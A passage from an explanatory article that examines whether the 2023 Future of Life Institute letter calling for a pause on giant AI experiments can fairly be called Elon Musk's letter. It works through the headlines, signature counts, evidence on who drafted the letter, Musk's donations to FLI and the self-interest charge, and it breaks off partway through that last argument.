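# Was the 2023 AI pause letter "Elon Musk's letter"?

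## The letter and the headlines that named it after Musk

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published in March 2023. FLI asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk, had signed the letter when the news broke. Much of the press put Musk's name first, and some outlets called the text "Elon Musk's AI letter".

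"Elon Musk's letter" can mean that Musk wrote the letter, led the campaign, signed it, paid for the organisation behind it or stood to gain from it. The evidence differs a lot between these claims. Most of the well-known early headlines did not credit him with writing the letter.

### What FLI asked for

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter of about 630 words, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) mainly called for a six-month pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors". If the companies could not arrange one quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. Any system that followed the protocols would have to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also asked policymakers for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large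 pools of computing power, watermarks to tell synthetic material from real, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

The pause that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked for was narrower than a halt to AI research in general. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff explained that the pause would leave products already on the market alone and would affect only "a very small pool of actors". They were vaguer about which training runs it would cover. The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4", and the FAQ only suggests a threshold on the total computation used in a training run.

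The letter includes the sentence "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." That fits awkwardly with the later headlines that named the letter after Musk, the most famous unelected tech leader among its signatories.

The letter's timing explains much of the attention it received. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the letter reached the press, and its chatbot ChatGPT had already helped set off a race between Microsoft and Google, the Associated Press reported. Most of the stories ran on a Wednesday, the same day the British government published its plans for regulating AI and two days after the European police agency Europol warned about criminal uses of chatbots. The signatories also had standing in the field. They included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI.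 Several researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, signed too.

The letter was newsworthy without Musk, but he was also newsworthy in his own right. In March 2023 he ran Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023), a Fortune story, reported that he had co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015, had been its biggest initial donor, and had left its board in 2018. *Elon Musk signs open letter calling for a pause on AI training* (Capelouto, 2023) retold Semafor's account of the break, in which Musk told Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that the venture had fallen fatally behind Google, proposed to run it himself, and left when the other founders refused. He had since criticised OpenAI for setting up a for-profit arm and taking billions from Microsoft.

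The letter called for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. Because Musk had signed it, editors could easily present it as part of a feud between him and OpenAI without misreporting anything.

FLI was much less familiar to general readers. Its president, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded it in 2014 with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others. A headline naming the Future of Life Institute would have needed a second line to explain what it was.

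### How many people signed

The letter is dated 22 March 2023, but FLI gave it to journalists under embargo, and coverage began a week later. TIME published *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) at 12:01 a.m. New York time on Wednesday 29 March. The article reported more than 1,000 names alongside Musk's. Later that morning, Capelouto put the total above 1,100.

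On Friday 31 March, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 signatures. The same day, Akhil (2023) told subscribers to the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* that over 30,000 people had signed.

Both can be right, because FLI had stopped displaying new names after pranksters added fake ones. Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reports that Altman and Bill Gates were at the top of the list before the embargo lifted. FLI told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that it had tightened its checks, but Altman's name then reappeared, followed by the rapper Ja Rule's. VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* also reports a fake signature from the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. FLI then posted a notice, which Gorrell copied, saying that it was still collecting signatures but would not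 display them until its vetting caught up. The page showed a little over 1,100 names at that point.

Reuters probably counted something close to the visible list, while FLI probably counted everyone who had filled in the form. In its FAQ, which it dated 31 March, FLI claimed over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors among the signatories. Those two groups alone exceed Reuters' total, which supports this explanation, though FLI kept editing the page after that date.

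The total has both risen and fallen since. A PDF that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) made on 5 May 2023 has 27,565 signatures, fewer than the newsletter had announced five weeks earlier. A copy of the letter's page at Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* shows 33,705 on 23 February 2026. The latest figure on FLI's own page, from some time after 24 March 2026, is 31,810. FLI may have removed fake or duplicate entries, which would explain the drops, but this is a guess. "About 30,000" is a safe round number.

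FLI listed Musk fourth in both the PDF and the newsletter. In the PDF's selection of prominent signatories, he comes after Bengio, Russell and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman. In the newsletter, he follows Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. FLI plainly wanted people to know that Musk had signed, but it did not present him as the leader.

### The headlines, sorted by what they attribute to Musk

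The TIME and Semafor headlines used the verb "signs", which is exactly what Musk did. The Guardian used "joins", as did the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National in *Elon Musk joins tech leaders in call for pause* (Fitzgerald, 2023). If anything, "joins" makes Musk less prominent, since it implies that others had signed before him. Kahn's headline in Fortune placed Musk and Wozniak "among" more than 1,100 signatories. A reader who saw only these headlines would have had a correct belief about Musk's role.

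Other editors wrote that Musk "and others" were calling for a pause. Reuters' first story ran under this kind of headline, for instance on KSL as *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'*. The New York Times ran *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I.*, and the CNN report by Kelly (2023) was titled *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for pause*. Axios used a shared possessive in *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development*.

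This wording is also true, in the sense that everyone who signs an appeal is making it. But "call for" can describe an author as well as a signatory, and when only one man is named and a thousand people are "others", it is natural to see him as the leader. The text under the headline usually corrected this impression for people who read that far. The New York Times' subheading was about more than 1,000 tech leaders and researchers and did not mention Musk, while the Reuters story at KSL named FLI as the issuer in its third paragraph.

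News agencies supply the same text to many outlets, which can write their own headlines, so the AP's story was presented as being about Musk in some places and not in others. The Independent ran it as *Musk, scientists call for halt to AI race sparked by ChatGPT* (O'Brien, 2023), and The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Elon Musk and prominent computer scientists call for a halt* (2023). Alabama Public Radio's headline, *Tech leaders urge a pause in the 'out-of-control' artificial intelligence race* (2023), left Musk out. All three versions open with the same sentences. Further down, where it covers who signed, the AP text credits FLI with organising the petition and lists Bengio, Russell and the researcher Gary Marcus before Musk.

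The headline of Reuters' 31 March follow-up, which used the phrase "Musk-backed campaign", is harder to classify. Backing a campaign can mean endorsing it or paying for it. Musk had endorsed this one, and his foundation was a donor to FLI (Reuters had to correct the story on the size of its donations), but neither fact means he paid for this letter. The body of the article used the more precise "co-signed by Elon Musk". Someone who saw only the headline could reasonably have concluded that the campaign was his project.

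Within a day or so, some headlines did call it Musk's letter. An Agence France-Presse story about the letter's critics ran in South Africa as Mail & Guardian's *Elon Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics* (2023) and in Malaysia as The Star's *Elon Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics* (2023). The story's first sentence correctly says the letter was "signed by" Musk and hundreds of experts, but the second says Musk and other luminaries "wrote" that AI could pose profound risks. NDTV, in India, also printed the second sentence. By FLI's account, its own staff wrote the letter and Musk had no part in writing it, so "wrote" is wrong if taken literally, though it was probably just a loose synonym for "signed".

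The headline of *Elon Musk And Other Tech Leaders Sign AI Open Letter* (2023), from the Philippine site Inquirer Technology, is accurate. But the same article's web page title is "Elon Musk Open Letter Urges Pause On AI", and its text uses the phrase "the Elon Musk open letter" three times, once in a picture caption. Nobody at the site seems to have chosen the phrase to make a point. It was a handy label, and it is the kind of phrase that people type into a search engine.

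None of these headlines explicitly describes Musk as leading the campaign. Nobody can say how common each wording was without counting all the coverage, but the big American and British outlets mostly printed things that were literally true. The misreading came more from the pictures and the order of the names. TIME, Semafor, Fortune, Axios, CNN and KSL all illustrated the story with pictures of Musk. KSL's photograph showed him at an unrelated industry event in Norway the previous August. The Philadelphia Inquirer named Musk in its headline but illustrated the story with OpenAI's logo.

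Some headlines didn't name Musk. Wired's was *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, and its subheading mentioned him last, after the "tech luminaries" and "renowned scientists". VICE also left him out of its headline, though its opening sentence named him first among the signatories.

Reporters returning to the story needed a quick way to remind readers which letter it was, and they used Musk's name. Within days, PC Gamer had published *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, which still describes him only as a signatory. Fortune went further. In March it had placed Musk "among over 1,100" signatories. By June, less than three months later, it had published Mollman (2023), *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*, whose full headline ends with the words "he called for". The headline leaves out the other signatories,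 although Mollman mentions them in his first sentence.

### One page with two names on it

On 30 March 2023, the South African news site Daily Maverick republished the letter's text under the label "Open letter". Daily Maverick's *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023) has "Future of Life Institute" as its byline, and the summary under the headline credits the same nonprofit with organising the letter. The illustration is a stock image of an abstract digital face.

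Daily Maverick then reproduces FLI's text almost word for word, with "compute" changed to "computers". Musk's name isn't in the text, and the article only links to the signatories at the bottom. Musk therefore appears only in the headline, where he is the first of the "experts" and the only one named.

Every statement on the Daily Maverick page is defensible, except perhaps the word "expert". Musk and others did urge a pause. Someone who scrolled past the page would remember Musk, though the byline named FLI as the author. Daily Maverick wasn't hiding the author, since it printed FLI's name twice.

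### The same habit with other names

Musk is not the only signatory to be singled out in a headline. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, announced the letter under the title *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. An institute will naturally lead with its own founder, but "joins" understates the role FLI describes, since it names Bengio as one of the experts it consulted on the wording. AFP's headline, by contrast, attributed the letter to Musk, who, according to FLI, first heard of it when he was asked to sign.

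The Future of Life Institute's next big appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, got similar coverage. Released in October 2025, it calls for a ban on developing AI that would far surpass human abilities until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute counts 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter has. Many headlines opened with Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, who signed along with other celebrities and many scientists.

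Editors lead with the name that most readers will recognise, which in 2025 was Prince Harry's. Few people would suppose that he had drafted a policy on superintelligence. Headlines naming Musk were more likely to mislead, because readers could easily believe that he had written the pause letter. He had co-founded OpenAI, whose model the letter singled out, and had warned about AI for years.

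## Who wrote the letter and what signing it meant

A drafter of an open letter writes the text or has a say in it before it is final. An organiser asks people to sign, deals with the press and publishes the letter. A signatory signs the finished text. One person can do all three, and Max Tegmark may well have, but on the available evidence Musk only signed.

### FLI's account of the drafting

The Future of Life Institute said in its FAQ that its own staff wrote the letter "in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell" and the heads of several nonprofits working on AI. It added that the other signatories took no part in writing it.

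That answer doesn't mention Musk, so it excludes him only by implication. It is also imprecise, because "such as" allows for experts FLI didn't name, and FLI named none of the nonprofit heads. Tegmark was more direct, telling Reuters for its 31 March story that Musk had no role in drafting the letter.

Both statements come from FLI, which had a reason to make them. Tegmark was answering people who thought Musk was using the campaign to slow a competitor, an idea he called "quite hilarious". His denial may be true, but it would be more convincing if someone outside FLI confirmed it.

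### Can anyone else confirm it?

Bengio and Russell are the obvious people to ask, as FLI named them both. *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, a post on Bengio's website, explains why he signed but doesn't mention that FLI had consulted him. Some of his phrasing could suggest that he helped write the letter, as when he says he is reiterating a long-held view "in this letter". But he also calls himself an optimist "despite what this letter may suggest", as if someone else had written it.

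David Remnick, the host of The New Yorker Radio Hour, asked Bengio how the letter came about. Bengio talked about the motive instead, saying that AI had improved unexpectedly fast and that "we" had only asked to stop the most powerful systems. On a World Economic Forum podcast, Russell was asked only why he had signed. He replied that people had misunderstood the letter and that regulation needed time to catch up with the technology. Neither man mentioned any role in drafting the letter in these answers.

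So neither man confirmed in these places that FLI had consulted him, let alone that Musk wasn't involved. They might not know whether Musk was, since someone who comments on a draft doesn't necessarily learn who else has seen it.

Outside support for FLI's role as organiser is easier to find. Mila, Bengio's institute, described the letter as "initiated by the Future of Life Institute" and Bengio as one of its co-signatories.

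Musk did not immediately reply when Reuters asked him for comment in March 2023. Three years later, during his court battle with OpenAI, the company's lawyer asked why he had not disclosed his own AI company, xAI, when he signed the letter. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a running log of the case, Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of other people had signed. It would be odd for an author to describe his own letter this way, but Musk may have been playing it down because it had become awkward for him in court.

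The best potential source of independent evidence is *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), for which two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) contacted early signatories that spring. Struckman and Kupiec called the first few hundred, whom FLI had approached personally, "unconsulted signatories". In their longer questionnaire, they asked when and how people had first heard of the letter, but they didn't report the answers in the paper, so "unconsulted" may only repeat what FLI had already said. They also wrote that FLI collected these signatures "weeks before" publication, which is doubtful because the letter names GPT-4, released only two weeks before the coverage began.

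FLI's account is very probably right. FLI gave it early and publicly, when the people it had consulted could easily have disputed it, and nothing Bengio, Russell or Musk said in these statements contradicts it. But only FLI's word supports the claim that Musk took no part in the drafting.

### When a signatory becomes an "author"

FLI had published another open letter in January 2015, which called for research on how to make AI safe and beneficial. Stephen Hawking and Musk both signed it. One online encyclopedia lists "Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, and dozens of artificial intelligence experts" as the letter's authors, but the first sentence of the same entry describes them as signatories.

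This case is harder than the 2023 one because Hawking and Musk both sat on FLI's scientific advisory board at the time, and an adviser might well see a draft. Still, according to the same entry, FLI drafted the letter and circulated it at its first conference, in Puerto Rico, about a week before making it public. The longer research-priorities document that went with it does have named authors: Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark. There is no sign that Hawking or Musk wrote any of it.

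Musk's signature on the pause letter makes him answerable for its request, but it doesn't show that he had a special part in the letter, which is what people mean when they call it his. Open letters are usually written as "we", and everyone who signs adopts the words as their own. Signatories could be called authors in this sense, but then the 2015 letter had more than 150 original authors and the pause letter has about 30,000.

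Musk isn't the only signatory to have been credited with writing the letter. On the day the news broke, Samuel (2023) described it in the title of his preprint, *Response to the March 2023 'Pause Giant AI Experiments'*, as "by Yoshua Bengio, signed by Stuart Russell, Elon Musk" and others. In the abstract, however, he counted Bengio among the people who had "signed on". Bengio's name was at or near the top of FLI's list, which probably explains the mistake. FLI says it consulted Bengio, so Samuel was closer to the truth than anyone who credited Musk, but being consulted didn't make Bengio the sole author.

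Six months later, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), a Semafor interview with Tegmark, gave him sole credit in its headline. Albergotti himself writes more carefully that Tegmark "helped lead the effort", and he opens by recalling that Musk, Wozniak "and other tech luminaries" had called for a pause. A reader could come away thinking of Tegmark as the author and Musk as the leader. Calling Tegmark the author is at least defensible, since he is president of FLI, which wrote the letter, although FLI's FAQ credits its staff and doesn't say which of them wrote it.

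### Which signatures were real

Musk did sign the letter, though the many prank signatures made it reasonable to wonder. Gorrell reported that Krystal Hu, a Reuters journalist, had confirmed the signatures of Musk and Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI. Musk has since talked several times about signing it.

Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* reports that one of the false signatures was in the name of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said on Twitter that he did not support the letter. This was worse than a joke signature from a rapper, because it was believable and presented an opponent as a supporter. FLI blamed people who had shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, which let others add names "incorrectly and maliciously". It then said that the names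 at the top of the list were genuine.

That assurance covers Musk, Bengio and Russell, but not the thousands of names further down. Some people who work in AI told Gorrell privately that they didn't trust the list at all, so the number of professors on it may not be reliable evidence that the letter was really a scientists' letter.

### What people thought they were signing

Signing the letter committed nobody to very much. FLI addressed its request to the laboratories, so a professor who signed did not have to pause anything. Signing also did not mean agreeing with all the other signatories. In his post, Bengio addressed the question of why he had signed alongside people whose politics were opposed to his. He replied that the letter was about one specific subject, and that nobody who signed it "become[s] bound by all the other statements of the signatories". FLI conceded that not all of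 its signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent".

To find out how far the disagreement went, Struckman and Kupiec sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They got 37 contributions. They interviewed 21 people, and the rest filled in one of two forms.

Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several doubted it was the right step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons given for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

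Signatories gave different reasons for signing. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many tech leaders, including people from industry, said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to prompt regulators to act, and thought a thousand signatures would achieve nothing without them. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry at the University of British Columbia, did like the idea of a pause, and also thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said he weighed up the text and found that "on average" it matched what he believed.

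Baeza-Yates's reason for signing is the most relevant to the question of Musk. He expected the letter to have an impact on the public "given the main signatories", though he did not say which ones he meant. Famous names evidently attracted at least one expert who disliked the text, as well as the reporters.

The contributors all thought companies were developing AI too fast, but otherwise their views differed greatly. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought that nobody could safely build anything more powerful than GPT-4, and that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to try. Many of the others worried far more about misinformation, lost jobs or the power of a few companies than about extinction. Nobody could tell from a signature alone which of these views a person held.

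The study is small. Struckman and Kupiec wrote it for an undergraduate course, it was not peer reviewed, and they admitted to "unabashed sampling bias". They drew on early signatories, many of them academics and some chosen for their link to MIT, and only on those who replied. The study therefore does not show that almost none of the tens of thousands of signatories expected a pause. People who found and filled in the form online may have been much more hopeful than professors whom FLI had approached.

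Their total of 50,000 signatures is also far above FLI's own counts. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"* still gave "more than 30,000" later in the year. The discrepancy doesn't affect the interviews, which are the useful part of the paper. Struckman and Kupiec let interviewees read and approve the passages about themselves, so the quotations are probably fair.

### What Musk expected

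Musk has described his own signature in much the same terms. At the VivaTech conference in France in June 2023, Mollman reported, he said "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause", and that he had wanted to say for the record that there should be one. In November, just after xAI released its first model, Grok, a user of X (formerly Twitter) pointed out that Musk had called for a pause only months before. Musk replied that he had signed "knowing it was futile" and had wanted to be "on record as recommending a pause", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Admits Signing Open Letter On AI Limits 'Was Futile'*.

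Benzinga's reporter wrote that this had left many people questioning his sincerity. But his low expectations alone are poor evidence of insincerity, because so many other signatories shared them, including Vardi, Alessandro Perilli and Tegmark. Perilli, a technology executive whom Struckman interviewed, didn't believe that anybody who signed had expected a pause. Tegmark, the letter's organiser, told Albergotti that he was "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause", and that his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down.

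A better reason for caution about Musk's remarks is that he made them after the letter came out. By June everyone could see that the laboratories had not stopped, and in November he was defending himself against a charge of hypocrisy. It was easy by then to say he had known the letter wouldn't work. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the MIT interviews, most of which took place in late April and early May.

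But some people had doubted the pause from the start. In March, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, guessed that the people behind the letter had probably meant it as "a conversation starter". In the post he wrote soon after signing, Bengio called the hope that the letter would be enough to slow the tech giants "slim", but he thought the discussion was worth starting.

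## Musk's money and the institute's independence

Musk's known gifts to FLI, which total $14 million, made him its best-known backer. But in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave FLI tokens worth far more. Reporters who wrote in March 2023 that Musk's foundation was FLI's main funder were therefore wrong, though the mistake was understandable.

### What Musk gave

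In *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, Galef (2015) announced on FLI's behalf that Musk would pay for a worldwide research programme on keeping AI beneficial. FLI was ten months old at the time. According to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that worked closely with FLI that year, it was then an all-volunteer organisation.

FLI was supposed to pass most of this money on. It invited researchers to apply for a first round of about $6 million in grants, which Musk's terms required it to pay out at $2 million a year for three years. Nearly 300 teams applied, and 37 projects won funding, on subjects such as how machines could learn what people want, the economic effects of AI and human control over weapons. Open Philanthropy thought there were more good proposals than Musk's money would cover, so it added $1,186,000.

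Stuart Russell led one of the 37 projects, and FLI says it consulted him on the pause letter eight years later. That is a very thin link between Musk's money and the letter. Dario Amodei helped Open Philanthropy assess the applications, and by 2023 he was running Anthropic, one of the laboratories that FLI wanted to pause. The field was so small in 2015 that its funding involved people on all sides of the later argument.

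The second gift was smaller but may matter more. *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (Alexander, 2022), a Bloomberg story that ran in Fortune, cites a tax filing showing that the Musk Foundation gave FLI $4 million in 2021. The story doesn't report any conditions on the money, so FLI may have been free to spend it on its own staff and campaigns. The grant was about 2.5% of the roughly $160 million that the foundation gave to nonprofits that year, compared with $55 million for St Jude Children's Research Hospital.

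There may have been other gifts, but probably no large ones in the year before the letter. FLI lobbies the German parliament, so it has to declare its donors there. In the Bundestag lobby register's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023), it declared no gifts above €20,000 for 2022, but it withheld its accounts, saying the audit wasn't finished.

Later years look similar. On an earlier version of its *Finances* page, FLI reported $85,000 in 2024 income from individual and new donors. In 2025 it received about €38.5 million, nearly all from the Lightcone Foundation, according to the Bundestag lobby register's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). Lightcone is not really an outside donor, because FLI gave it a $162.6 million grant to set it up, according to Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile for grant seekers.

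Musk could still have given more from 2016 to 2020 or in the first weeks of 2023. He could also have given through an intermediary that doesn't name the donors behind its grants.

### How small a share it was

Buterin's gift was in Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency. InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles nonprofits, values the gift at $665.8 million. FLI's 2021 tax return, which Intellispect reproduces, lists almost exactly the same figure for all its non-cash gifts that year.

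That was the value on paper. Few people were buying Shiba Inu, and Buterin had expected FLI to get only $10 million to $25 million for the tokens, according to *Vitalik Buterin questions political pivot by AI safety group*, a summary of a report by the cryptocurrency news site The Block. But FLI raised nearly $500 million. Its tax return is broadly consistent with this, showing a net loss of $123.6 million on asset sales and assets of $537.2 million at the end of 2021.

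Musk's two gifts and Buterin's total $679.8 million at the reported value, and Musk's share is about 2%. If Buterin's gift is valued at $500 million instead, Musk's share is just under 3%.

These percentages leave out other donors. A profile of FLI on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and reports about 1,500 donations by the end of 2022. Including other donors' gifts would make Musk's share slightly smaller. Unknown gifts from Musk would make it larger, but even at the lower value for Buterin's tokens, he would have to have given over $40 million more to reach a tenth of the total.

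Musk's $10 million was several times what Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together gave FLI before 2021, and he may well have been its largest donor for its first six years. It was fair to describe FLI as "funded by Musk" in 2016, but that description was badly out of date by 2023.

### How "primarily funded" got into the news

Reporters had described FLI as Musk's project before the pause letter existed. In late 2022 Politico wrote about FLI's lobbying over the European Union's AI Act, and NEWS.am, an Armenian news site, summarised the article. It described FLI as a group backed by Musk and called him its "most prominent patron", and it also named Buterin and Jaan Tallinn as backers. Musk was the most prominent patron, but readers can easily misread that as meaning he was the largest.

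Reuters made a stronger claim on 29 March 2023, reporting in the version at KSL that FLI was "primarily funded by the Musk Foundation", along with Founders Pledge, a London charity linked to effective altruism, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. It cited the EU's transparency register, a public list of organisations that lobby the EU. Organisations fill in their own entries, so the information presumably came from FLI.

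Reuters didn't report which year the entry covered or how much each donor had given. The most likely year is 2021. An entry for 2022 is less likely, because FLI told the German parliament that it had received no large gifts that year. FLI's tax return for 2021 lists $670.5 million in gifts, of which only $4.65 million was cash. The Musk Foundation's $4 million would be about 86% of that cash. If FLI listed only cash donations in the register, "primarily funded by the Musk Foundation" would be a correct reading of the entry but would describe FLI very misleadingly. This is a reconstruction, though, and FLI may have filled in the form differently.

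The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which is on the list, manages charitable funds for many donors, so the source of the money can't be identified from its name. It also received $10 million from FLI in 2021, more than twice what the Musk Foundation gave FLI that year.

TheBlaze's *Elon Musk, tech experts urge AI labs to pump the brakes* has the same "primarily funded" line, also credited to the EU register. Bloomberg's story, which the insurance magazine Carrier Management reprinted, called the Musk Foundation FLI's "biggest contributor" and gave no source. Bloomberg's claim was wrong for both 2021 and FLI's history as a whole.

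In its follow-up of 31 March, Reuters first called the Musk Foundation FLI's primary donor, then corrected this to "a major donor". The new wording is accurate, since $14 million is a lot for an institute that had four employees at the end of 2021. But Reuters kept "Musk-backed campaign" in the headline and did not mention Buterin or give any amounts in the corrected story, so readers still couldn't tell that someone else had given far more.

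The reporters could have known that Buterin was a donor, since Politico had named him as one the year before, but they may not have known how much he gave. FLI now describes the gift as "widely-reported", but as late as March 2024 Politico still ran an article by Brendan Bordelon headlined "The little-known AI group that got $660 million". A reporter checking FLI's funding on deadline in March 2023 would reasonably have turned to an official register and trusted it.

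### Musk's seat as an adviser

Musk was on FLI's scientific advisory board in 2015 and stayed for years. The March 2022 version of Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* article lists him among 14 board members, including Russell and the actors Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman. Alexander still described him as an adviser in December 2022, three months before the letter.

It is unclear when Musk stopped being an adviser. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 page *Our people* lists directors and staff but no outside advisers. The institute still had a separate profile of Musk online in March 2026, which mentions no role for him there. But the profile calls his car company Tesla Motors, a name the company dropped in 2017, so the institute probably hadn't updated the text for years. Musk may not have been an adviser on the day the letter came out, but the safest assumption is that he was, because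 Alexander's article is the source closest to that date.

Advisers have no vote, and Musk was not one of FLI's five trustees in 2021, who were Max Tegmark, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Jaan Tallinn and Victoria Krakovna. All five were founders of the institute, and the same five are its directors in 2026. The board of advisers also had two film actors on it, so its purpose seems to have been to lend famous names to a young organisation more than to run it. Still, an adviser who is also a donor can expect access to the people who run the institute.

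### From funding to control

People who call the letter Musk's because of his donations rarely spell out their argument, which is that Musk gave FLI millions of dollars, donors on that scale steer an institute's positions, and Musk therefore steered the letter. The first premise is true, and the second has some merit.

Donors influenced what FLI did, at least when it was distributing their own money. Open Philanthropy's 2015 grant is a well-documented example of what a donor could get. For $1.2 million, Open Philanthropy saw all the research proposals and reviewers' reports, sent representatives to the meeting that decided the awards, and suggested changes to how FLI ran the process. It also noted that FLI had a reason to present things favourably because it wanted the money. Musk had committed over eight times as much to the same programme. His rule about equal yearly payments made it nearly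 impossible for FLI to spend the whole budget if it funded any shorter projects. Open Philanthropy's money got around that problem.

The 2021 gift was also large compared with FLI's running costs. FLI spent about $16.1 million that year, including $13.5 million in grants to others, which left around $2.5 million for everything else. Musk's $4 million could have paid for everything else for a year and a half. His foundation had $9.4 billion in assets at the end of 2021, so FLI could hope for much more. Staff at an institute in that position can guess what would annoy a donor and avoid it without being told.

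But by 2023 FLI no longer needed Musk's money. Its assets at the end of 2021 would have covered more than 30 years of spending at that year's rate, so FLI could have ignored a threat from Musk to stop giving. His name was also already a problem for FLI in Brussels, where his behaviour as Twitter's new owner could make lawmakers nervous about talking to it, according to the Politico article that NEWS.am summarised.

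Musk and FLI shared a worry about advanced AI, which is at least as likely to have led him to donate as to have come from his influence. FLI's founders set it up to work on risks from technology before he donated anything, and a donor has no need to steer an organisation that already agrees with him.

Buterin gave FLI dozens of times as much as Musk did, and he has since publicly criticised it for moving from the technical plans it started with to cultural and political action. That its largest donor objects to its change of direction is evidence against the idea that big donors control FLI. This evidence isn't conclusive, because his gift was unconditional and he never expected it to be worth so much. A donor who wanted control would probably have given in instalments, with conditions, as Musk did in 2015.

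FLI says that donors don't set its positions. The current version of Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes Buterin as "our largest donor by far" and denies that he has any formal or informal role in its decisions. Both *Finances* and the institute's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* make one exception, for Tallinn, who has given money and votes as one of the five directors. FLI therefore accepts that Tallinn has a say in its positions, but as a director, which Musk never seems to have been.

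Any institute would say this about its donors, and FLI wrote these pages years after the letter. Its finances page comes closest to covering Musk where it says that no other donor "past or present influences FLI's positions". Read strictly, the present tense covers only current influence. FLI probably meant to cover 2023 as well, but outsiders cannot check this from a web page.

Even a donor with influence over an institute isn't involved in everything it publishes. To show that Musk steered this letter, critics would need more specific evidence, such as a message to Tegmark about a draft or a grant for the campaign. The known gifts don't show this, because the first was for research grants and the second came more than a year before OpenAI released GPT-4.

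FLI now refuses money from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any task. On its finances page, it names Anthropic and "Elon Musk's SpaceXAI", the successor to xAI. An earlier version of the page gave the general rule without naming any companies, so FLI evidently decided later that Musk's company was worth mentioning. The policy doesn't settle whether FLI was independent of Musk in 2023, because it applies to companies, and the money FLI is known to have received from Musk came from him and his foundation.

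## Criticisms that rest on Musk's name, and their effect

Musk already had an AI company when he signed the pause letter. He had registered X.AI Corp., better known as xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, 13 days before the date on the letter and 20 days before the press reported on the letter. Journalists found the filing in mid-April, and Musk announced the company on 12 July.

Some critics have argued that the letter served Musk's interests, and others have called him a hypocrite for signing it. Both charges have some force against Musk but much less bearing on the letter. The most serious objections to the letter would still apply if he had never signed it.

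### The charge of self-interest

People made this charge before they could have known about X.AI Corp. Tegmark was already dismissing it to Reuters on 31 March. It was probably a guess then, based on Musk's quarrel with OpenAI. Two weeks later, news of the company's registration gave it some support.

OpenAI's lawyers made the fullest version of this criticism after Musk sued the company over its turn towards profit. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) alleged that he "quietly created" xAI and then, days later, "noisily supported" a moratorium on anything more advanced than GPT-4. According to OpenAI, the moratorium would have held the company back while everyone else, "most notably Musk", caught up.

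Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Musk was building a rival to OpenAI when he signed.
2. A pause would have helped the rival catch up.
3. He signed for that reason.
4. The letter therefore served Musk, and people should distrust it.

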